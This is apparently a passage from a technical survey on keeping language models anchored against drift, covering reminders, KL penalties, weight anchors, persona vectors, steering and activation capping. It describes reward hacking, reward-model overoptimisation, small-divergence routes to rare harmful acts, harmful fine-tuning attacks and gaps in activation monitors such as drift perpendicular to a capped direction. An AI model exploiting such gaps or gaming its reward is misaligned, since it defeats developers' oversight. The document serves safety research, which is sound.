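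A conversation can also settle without returning to its anchor. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the view that a model with no human partner converges on the character its training reinforced most. A restoring force towards that character could keep a conversation stable but far from its instructions.

### Reminders

In Dongre and colleagues' equation, a reminder subtracts δ from the divergence. This is a restoring term in the strict sense only if δ increases with the deviation. A reminder on a fixed schedule makes the same correction whether the model has drifted a little or a lot.

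In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, using four models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) talking to a friend about school. Every four turns, four judging models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end. The friend's later messages never restated the student's character, whereas a customer-service agent's questions repeatedly bring up the customer's goal. Leins and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why they saw a continuing decline and Dongre and colleagues saw a plateau.

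A two-sentence reminder slowed the later decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the full description slowed it by 35% to 38%. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, the score fell by an average of 0.55 points over intervals with a two-sentence reminder and 4.77 points over intervals without one. The 4.77 figure includes the steep decline at the start, but the pattern suggests the effect wore off quickly. Sending reminders only after drift crossed a threshold worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule.

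A more specific correction worked much better. A separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the first measurement, symptom by symptom, and wrote a short instruction to correct the differences. This cut the rate of decline by 87%, and the final score averaged 18.9. Of these methods, it is the closest to a true restoring term, because the correction depends on the measured deviation. The result may overstate how well the method works, since the instructions targeted the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. The first measurement also served as the anchor, so any drift in the opening four turns became part of the target.

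## Penalties for departing from a reference model

The KL penalty is the most widely used restoring term in training language models with reinforcement learning. When the reward is fixed, a short calculation gives the exact point where training would settle.

### The optimum under a fixed reward

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to an output y, π(y) the trained model's probability and R(y) the reward. Training maximises

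Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another changes nothing, so each output must have the same marginal value. That value is R(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the total 1. The optimum is the reference model with each output reweighted by its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier.

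Suppose a behaviour has a reference probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and earns one unit more reward than any alternative. Optimizing the penalized reward multiplies those odds by e^(1/β). At β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4 and the probability rises to 0.45. Reducing β fivefold, to 0.1, raises the factor to about 22,000 and the probability to 0.9996.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) derives two limits from the formula. The trained model never produces an output that the reference could not, and with a right-or-wrong reward, no output becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference. The second limit is very loose at the penalty strengths developers use. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common β for training on checkable answers, which sets the limit at e^25, or about 72 billion.

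The resulting shift of 1/β in the logit is the steady offset b/(k−a) of the linear equation, where the bias b is the reward advantage of one unit, k is the penalty weight β, and a is zero because the reward does not depend on the model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the penalised objective is strictly concave, so it has a single peak. Training that steadily increases the objective reaches that peak from any starting point that gives every output some probability.

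### When the model's own vote sets the reward

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference as the prior and exp(R/β) as the weight of the evidence. Under majority voting, the model's current belief determines what counts as evidence, and the single peak can split in two.

This worked example is not from a published paper. A problem has two possible answers, and a fixed reference model gives the right one with probability 0.7, a logit of 0.85. The reward is 1 for whichever answer is currently more probable under the model being trained and 0 for the other, as in a majority vote among very many samples. Training moves the model's logit toward 0.85 + 1/β while the right answer is more probable, and toward 0.85 − 1/β while the wrong one is. The second value is a stable state only if it is below zero, because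 only then is the wrong answer more probable there.

| β | Probability of the right answer, if it leads | Probability of the right answer, if the wrong one leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99998 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | no such state |

The wrong state disappears when β is above about 1.18 (1/β < 0.85). At lower values of β, both states are stable, with the boundary between them at even odds. A model that starts at the reference moves to the right state unless something disturbs it. A shift shared across problems, like the one in Ding's model, could push the model past even odds on this problem, and the penalty would then hold it near the wrong state even though the reference still favours the right answer. At β = 0.5, the wrong state scores 0.54 on the penalised objective and the right state scores 0.85, but gradual training cannot cross from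 one to the other because each small step towards even odds lowers the score.

Temporarily strengthening the penalty can rescue the model. Raising β to 1.5 leaves 0.82 as the only state. Once the model has passed even odds, lowering β to 0.5 moves it to 0.945.

The penalty strength β needed to remove the wrong state depends on how often the reference model gives the right answer. The threshold is 0.46 if the reference is right 90% of the time and about 5 if it is right 55% of the time. If the reference is right only 40% of the time, a β above about 2.5 removes the right state instead.

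A weaker penalty is enough when the majority vote is taken over few samples. With three samples, an answer is rewarded if at least one of the other two matches it, so the right answer's average advantage in reward is 2p−1 instead of 1. If the reference model gives the right answer with probability 0.7, the wrong state disappears when β exceeds about 0.27. Both thresholds are far above the 0.005 that He and colleagues used in the runs where the penalty only delayed collapse.

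### What a small divergence allows

A model can differ greatly from the reference in one behaviour even when the KL divergence between them is low. If the reference does something with probability q, a model can do it every time with a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from the reference, by dropping all outputs that don't involve the behaviour and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. The divergence is 2.3 nats when q is 0.1 and 13.8 nats when q is one in a million. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, 13.8 nats is an average of 0.014 nats per token.

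Occasional bad behaviour incurs an even smaller penalty. Raising the probability of an act from one in a million to one in a hundred, a 10,000-fold increase, adds 0.08 nats of divergence. This change would be negligible if the act were using a slightly odd phrase, but it could be serious if the act were deleting a user's files.

The size of the reward determines whether the model makes such a change. If the one-in-a-million act earns one extra unit, β must be above about 0.11 to keep the act's probability below 1% at the optimum. Doubling the reward doubles the β required.

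A change confined to the answer tokens also adds little to the KL penalty, as in the run that ended up answering "1" to nearly everything. Ye and colleagues proved that if a model instead reached agreement by collapsing its reasoning, the penalty would grow at least in proportion to the length of that reasoning. The penalty therefore restrains widespread changes in wording more than it restrains a brief change that alters the outcome.

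### Rewards with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the measured reward has a *heavy tail* under the reference model, then for any target reward, however high, and any nonzero limit on divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. A heavy tail means that the chance of the reward exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

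Such a policy mostly behaves like the reference but produces extreme rewards slightly more often. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference, and the new policy raises it to 10/t. At t = 1,000, one output in a hundred scores above 1,000, the average reward rises by about 15, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, only one output in 100,000 scores above t, but those scores are so high that the average still rises by about 15. The divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

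With a light tail, aiming for higher rewards does not reduce the divergence this trick requires. If the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), raising that chance to 10/t adds about 10 to the average reward and requires about 10 nats of divergence at either value of t. Kwa and his co-workers prove that under light tails, bounding the divergence always bounds the gain, and that the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

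The harm comes from errors in the reward. Suppose the measured reward is the true value plus an error, and the true value is light-tailed but the error makes the measured reward heavy-tailed. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high measured reward while their true value is no better than the reference's. If the error and the true value are instead independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

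The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but training might not produce them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 pieces of text written by a Llama model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with extreme rewards. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have moved the policy 13.35 nats from the reference model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases.

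Kwa and colleagues propose using a reward that is bounded or has a light tail. A majority vote meets this condition because its reward is 0 or 1. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy within D nats of the reference can raise its average reward by at most √(D/2), so a divergence of 0.0003 nats allows a gain of at most about 0.012. But limiting a reward can distort it. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to consider very large gains or losses. A bounded reward can also be wrong, as the two-answer example shows.

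### References that only imitate

The reference model usually stands in for something developers trust, such as the people whose writing it learned to predict. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model can stay close to a reference model that imitates people and still drift away from those people.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns are at most two miles apart if each is a mile from a third. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and the imitator, having limited data, gives it a probability of 1%. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A trained model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because the model sometimes takes that action.

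The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every policy a computer program could follow and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that might describe the person being imitated, another behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues the reward. Because the event has never happened, no past data can distinguish the two, and the imitator must give the second program some probability. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is lower by a factor of 2^20, about a million, and switching to it increases the agent's divergence from the imitator by about 14 nats. This increase occurs only once, however long the agent then pursues the reward.

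More training data helps very little. It makes the simplest new event more complicated to describe, but the theorem shows that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The argument assumes that simple new events keep occurring, that the agent is capable enough to exploit them, and that nearly maximal reward is harmful. No real language model is such an imitator, so the theorem is a warning about where better imitation might lead, not a prediction about a particular system.

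Cohen and co-workers tested part of the argument by training an agent to play a teacher. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and its total divergence from the reference over a 256-token conversation was capped at 10 or 20 nats. The agents often fell silent. A silent teacher tended to get an empty reply, which the scoring model rated as neutral, worth half the maximum. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns, and continuing the silence after that added almost none. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total cap.

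GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the unmodified Mixtral a better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who kept saying nothing to a polite student. If they are right, even agents within 10 nats of the imitator were more than 10 nats from real teachers. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can stay close to an imitator and still behave in simple, inhuman ways, but not the further claim that the reward-maximising behaviour is itself simple.

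Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the usual imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Under suitable settings, the set includes the correct model with high probability. When it does, any action the person would never take gets a probability of zero, and the divergence from the imitator is at least as large as the divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. These requests become rare over time. However, nobody yet knows how to approximate the method efficiently, and it could also rule out useful behaviour that no human would have shown.

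### How far optimisation should go

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a model moves steadily away from its reference while being optimised for an imperfect reward. They used one reward model in place of human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on that model's labels, then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward continued to overestimate the improvement.

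For reinforcement learning, their fitted curve is

gold reward gained = d(A − B ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and A and B depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at e^(−2), or about 14%, of the divergence at which the whole gain has disappeared. If a model loses its entire gain by 100 nats, for example, its best point was at about 14 nats.

In their setup, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at any given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty limited how far the model moved from the reference model, which stopping training early could also have done.

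*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The formula fitted the models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic function of the divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not remove the decline in win rate.

Kwa and colleagues point out that light-tailed, independent errors should not produce such a decline. They suspect that the errors depend on true quality, so that the outputs a reward model overrates most tend to be worse. If so, a reward model can be unsafe to optimise even when its errors are light-tailed.

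Better data move the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1+2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise this limit. Doubling M therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence.

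They tested the effect of data by varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M, although log M itself fitted about as well in some tests. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a new one, so the rule for setting K still needs to be tested in ordinary training.

With no outside comparisons, M is zero and so is the bound, whatever the divergence. This is because the reference model in this analysis contains no information about which responses are better. Real models contain some, which is why majority voting can help at first, but the bound gives no reason to expect further gains from moving far from the reference on the model's own judgement.

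### Why some recipes dropped the penalty

In 2025, several widely used recipes for training on checkable answers removed the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that a learned reward model is accurate only near the outputs it was trained on, so a penalty helps keep the policy in that region. A rule that compares a final answer with the correct one does not lose accuracy when the model starts writing differently. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computing time of running the reference model.

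*DAPO* (2025), which produced the DAPO-17k problems, gives another reason to omit the penalty. Learning to reason at length moves a model far from where it began, so a pull towards the starting point opposes the change developers want. *UloRL* (2025) followed the same recipe, and *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) also used no penalty in its main experiments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the penalty as typical when the reward is a learned model, because the policy may exploit that model's errors.

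The case for dropping the penalty holds only as far as the checker is reliable, and only for what the checker measures. A program that compares final answers cannot detect whether the model's explanations have become unreadable or whether it has lost an unrelated skill. The case also does not extend to self-assigned rewards such as a majority vote, which compares answers by a rule but takes its target from the model.

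A weak penalty can also serve to steady individual updates. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a penalty with β = 0.04 made training collapse when rewards were sparse. That penalty compared the model with the recent version that had produced the training samples, so it limited each round's change without tying the model to its starting point.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found a similar benefit with the initial model as the reference. Developers often save time by training on samples from a slightly older copy of the model, but this can make training unstable. A penalty with β = 0.005 stabilized runs that became unstable without one. A penalty this weak can therefore stabilize training while barely limiting where the model ends up.

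### Which way to measure the divergence

The usual penalty, *reverse KL*, averages over what the trained model does, while *forward KL* averages over what the reference does. Reverse KL is infinite if the model adopts a behaviour that the reference never shows. Forward KL rises only slightly when the model adds new behaviour, but it is infinite if the model completely abandons something the reference does. If a model puts 10% of its probability on something the reference never does and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions, the forward KL is only 0.11 nats.

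*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum for each direction. The table shows both optima for the behaviour that starts at 0.1 and earns one extra unit.

| β | Final probability, reverse KL | Final probability, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |
| 0.04 | above 0.9999 | 0.96 |

Forward KL preserves more of the alternatives than reverse KL when the penalty is weak. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that forward KL still lets one strategy take over once the reward gap is large compared with the penalty weight β. With a gap of one unit, the other strategies together keep at most β times their original share. Keeping alternatives is a disadvantage when the favoured behaviour is correct. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that KL in either direction,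 applied to the whole policy, prevents the model from reaching perfect correctness.

Switching from reverse to forward KL would hardly help in the two-answer voting example. The wrong state would disappear at a β of 1.25 instead of 1.18.

Experiments disagree about whether forward or reverse KL trains better models, partly because they use different references. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results on mathematics with reverse KL. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that forward KL made learning steadier but lowered final performance, though its reference was the model that produced the samples. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL much better when the reference was a filtered copy of the current model, because strictly imitating such a makeshift target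 did harm. These tests compared task performance, which is a poor guide to how well each direction prevents drift. Reverse KL has a clear advantage for preventing new harmful behaviour, because it stops the model from producing outputs that have zero probability under the reference.

### Penalties that do not pull

A training program cannot add up the divergence over every possible answer, so it estimates it from samples. Let r be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained model's. The estimator K1 is −ln r, and K3 is r − 1 − ln r. Suppose the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.8, the reference gives it 0.5, and only one other token is possible. K1 is 0.47 for the first token and −0.92 for the other, while K3 is 0.095 for the first and 0.584 for the other. Over tokens sampled from the trained model, both estimators average 0.19 nats, the true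 divergence, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less.

An estimate that is correct on average can still produce an incorrect pull. The program can subtract the estimate from the reward, which changes how strongly each sample is reinforced, or add it to the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate it directly. Shah and co-workers derived the average effect of each choice. The table shows the pull on the logit that their formulas give for the two-token example with β = 1, beside what they observed when training language models on mathematics.

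| Estimator and placement | Pull towards the reference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.22 | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.08 | collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 0.30 | stable |

Only K1 in the reward gives the correct pull for reverse KL. With K1 in the loss, the estimate of the divergence is right on average, but the restoring term averages zero and only adds noise. With K3 in the reward, the restoring term has the wrong sign in this example and pushes the model away from its anchor. A developer who checked only the reported divergence and the chosen β would not notice either fault.

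K3 in the loss is the standard choice in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. It behaves like forward KL on each token, so developers who use it may be applying a different penalty from the one they intended. At β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues got better results with K1 in the reward. The relative improvement averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training subject for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

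Using samples from an older copy of the model causes another error. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that K3 can then give enormous weight to tokens that the current model has made very unlikely. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.001, r is 500. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled, which removes the bias and reduces the influence of such tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) instead uses half the squared difference in log-probability, which gives the correct pull when added to the loss and avoids K3's exponential growth.

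### Choosing the strength

The DeepSeek team found that the best β varies by subject, and that mathematics can improve with a weak penalty or none. Smaller values of β also generally gave higher scores in Shah and colleagues' runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) used a β of only 0.001, even with checkers that sometimes make mistakes. Weak penalties suit a reward that comes largely from outside the model. In the voting example, where the model sets its own target, a β of 0.001 would leave a stable wrong state unless the reference was almost perfectly certain of the right answer.

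The best penalty strength can also change during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a constant β with a β divided by the current round number. The decreasing penalty did notably better, though updating the reference model did better still.

A designer could also weaken the pressure that the penalty opposes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. Its alternative divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Two equally good answers would then each keep half the probability. Under a large majority vote, however, the losing answer earns no reward,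 so its share of the probability is zero even when it is correct.

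## Anchors in weights and internal activations

A KL penalty acts on a model's outputs. Developers can also anchor the model's weights or its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes for each piece of text. An anchor on the activations can keep working after training, so it can also act on drift during a conversation.

### Springs on the weights

The simplest weight anchor adds a quadratic penalty to the training loss:

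(λ/2) Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i and θᵢ⁰ is its starting value. The penalty pulls each weight back with a force of λ times its displacement, so λ corresponds to k. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) found this penalty much more effective for adapting trained networks to new tasks than the usual one, which pulls weights towards zero.

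But equal distances in weight space can produce very different changes in behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.90, a logit of 2.2. Raising weight A by one unit raises that logit by 10, and raising weight B by one unit raises it by 0.1. Lowering A by 0.3 cuts the probability of refusal to 0.31, while lowering B by 0.3 incurs the same penalty but leaves the probability at 0.90.

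Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed *elastic weight consolidation*, which holds each weight in proportion to its importance:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

The importance Fᵢ, called the Fisher information, is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the model's outputs changes with weight i. In the example, F is 10,000 times as large for A as for B. Suppose a new task requires the two weights to fall by a total of 1. The equal penalty is smallest when each weight falls by 0.5, which lowers the probability of refusal to 0.05. Elastic weight consolidation puts nearly all of the change on B, and the probability of refusal stays at 0.89.

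*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the weights of a well-aligned model change by a small amount Δθ, the KL divergence from its original behaviour is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the full matrix of importances. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses the same matrix to set step sizes. Steps along different directions u change behaviour equally when their lengths are proportional to 1/√(uᵀFu), so B can move 100 times as far as A.

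Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight prevented this but left the network unable to learn the new task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network remembered the earlier tasks and learned the new one. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiment in a paper with the same title as Kirkpatrick's and again found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

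The method uses only the diagonal of F, so it treats each weight as if it acted alone. If 1,000 weights affect refusal equally and all shift by the same small amount in the harmful direction, their effects add up before they are squared, and the true divergence is 1,000 times the diagonal estimate.

### Weight anchors and safety training

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless tasks. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards and how well the model did the new task.

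| Method | Attacks succeeding after maths training | Maths score | Attacks succeeding after code training | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Matching the original activations | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Replaying safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

Elastic weight consolidation gave weak protection in one case and reduced the new skill by more than half in the other. Matching activations worked better on harmless data. But when a fifth of the maths training set was harmful, 55.6% of attacks succeeded against that method, compared with 3.5% when the program replayed stored safety examples. The replayed examples cover the behaviour at risk, whereas the activation penalty only compares the two models on the data the user supplies.

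Springer and colleagues offer one reason why weight anchors fail. Developers measure importance at the start, but the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change. Even if the first updates avoid those directions, the curvature of the new task's loss can push later updates into them. Under the conditions of their theorem, the damage at first grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by 16. Their experiments did not test the fourth-power law but confirmed that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. Movement along those directions mostly distinguished harmful fine-tuning datasets from harmless ones when all weights were trainable, but did not do so clearly with *low-rank adapters*, small added matrices that developers often train in place of the full weights. Alssum and colleagues used such adapters, which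 may partly explain their weak result.

The total distance the weights move is also a poor indicator of drift. In a 64-layer model trained by reinforcement learning to write code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found that the weights of nearly every layer changed by similar amounts, but the middle half of the layers accounted for the whole change in behaviour. The direction of change may be more informative. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the main direction of weight updates at steps 20 and 80. The similarity was about 0.8 in a normal run and about 0.2 lower in a run where the model learned to exploit flaws in its reward.

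Holding weights close to their starting values can even favour an unwanted change. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) told a model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained copies of the original model on 25,800 of these sequences. The trained copy named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when every weight could change, and 87% of the time with the most restricted adapter. With 10,000 sequences, copies with larger adapters barely picked up the preference, but they picked it up strongly once a penalty pulled the adapters' changes towards zero, and so towards the original model. Feng and colleagues suggest that a general liking for cats is a simpler change than memorising the numbers, and that penalties favour simple changes. In a related test where every weight could change, penalising distance from the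 starting weights increased the transfer only slightly.

### Finding a trait in the activations

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. A *persona vector* is a direction in that space associated with a trait such as malice or sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. To find the vector for malice, a program asks the model the same questions under an instruction to be evil and an instruction to be helpful. A judging model discards answers that do not show the intended character. The program then averages the activations over the remaining answers and subtracts:

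v = mean activation when evil − mean activation when helpful.

If v has length 1, the *projection* ⟨h,v⟩ measures how far an activation h lies along v. The change in this projection over training, or between two turns of a conversation, is a deviation x in the sense used earlier.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked seven traits in this way at successive points in training. When all weights were trainable, the amount of movement levelled off within ten steps in all four model architectures, so it no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

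### Steering against a trait

The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of v from the activations while the model is answering. *Preventative steering* instead adds v during training and removes it afterwards. Because v already supplies the unwanted trait, training is less likely to encode the trait in the weights.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They trained the model on subtly harmful answers in one subject, which can make a model behave badly in others, and then measured how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions. They also tested a penalty on the squared distance between the model's activations and those of the original model.

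| Subject of the harmful data | No defence | Activation-distance penalty | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 26.8% | 1.0% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 20.2% | 0.2% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 24.4% | 1.8% |

The distance penalty had almost no effect on misalignment, while steering reduced it by 97% on average. Steering did not prevent the model from learning unusual arithmetic rules from examples, but it did prevent improvement in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's mathematics score from 66% to 91%, whereas the score stayed at 66% with weak steering and fell to 38% with strong steering. This may be because the steered model has to write its own answers in reinforcement learning. Mixing 5% of carefully chosen ordinary conversations into the harmful data reduced misalignment by 94%, and mixing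 in randomly chosen ones did not harm the mathematics training.

A later audit found side effects and weaker suppression. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination. Even the strongest steering left the hallucination score between 70% and 95%. The same steering cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4% on one model and from 61% to 22% on another. Part of that drop may come from undoing damage the training data had done to the models' refusals.

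Steering against sycophancy had mixed effects. On one test, the largest model's rate of compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%, while a second test showed no change and a third showed a small improvement. General knowledge scores stayed nearly constant, so testing ability alone would have missed these changes. Each result comes from a single run, but together they show that steering one trait can change another.

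### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* applies the same idea to a model's whole character. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate. They also recorded answers in the models' normal character. The axis is the average activation in the normal character minus the average over the roles.

Position on the axis measures distance from the assistant, which is related to harm but not the same thing. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers. Across many roles, position correlated with later harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52.

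In the same measurements, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Drift along the axis therefore looks more like a push from the user, a changing b in the linear equation, than a deviation that compounds inside the model. But a feedback loop can still run through the user, whose messages respond to the model's earlier replies.

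One conversation also suggested a natural restoring force. Qwen began by playing a broker who sold inside information, but a series of practical questions brought it back to its usual range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

*Activation capping* replaces this unreliable return with a fixed limit. At each token, the program changes the activation to

h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0),

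where v is the assistant axis and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the program adds two units of v. If the projection is 7, the program changes nothing. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-playing data and capped eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tried to give the model a harmful character. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Without capping, such prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, so at least a quarter would still succeed after a 60% reduction. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold based on results from these same tests, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. In separate conversations with simulated users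 in distress, the capped models suggested outside support where the uncapped ones had encouraged isolation.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) repeated the capping of Qwen 3 32B in a small test on one of these conversations. The cap held while the model wrote its replies. While the model read the user's messages, its position on the axis hardly depended on the character it was playing, so a monitor should measure only the replies. Models moved little along the axis in coding conversations, but they could still change in other ways, such as those Ding and colleagues found in long coding sessions.

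### When the direction is slightly wrong

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two separate English extractions had a cosine of 0.97, but the other languages' cosines with English ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's normal state fell below the English threshold, so an English cap would alter even ordinary replies in those languages.

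This matters for an anchor because a model held in place along a measured direction can still move at right angles to it. Suppose a deviation grows at rate a along a trait's true direction, and a cap fixes the model's position along a measured direction whose cosine with the true one is c. If nothing else opposes the deviation, it grows at right angles to the measured direction at the rate a(1−c²). The table uses a = 0.10 and treats each language's own axis as the true direction.

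| Measured direction | Cosine | Steps for the deviation to double |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 7 |
| English axis, Swahili conversation | 0.38 | 8 |
| English axis, average language | 0.74 | 15 |
| English axis, Spanish conversation | 0.91 | 41 |
| Second English extraction | 0.97 | 114 |

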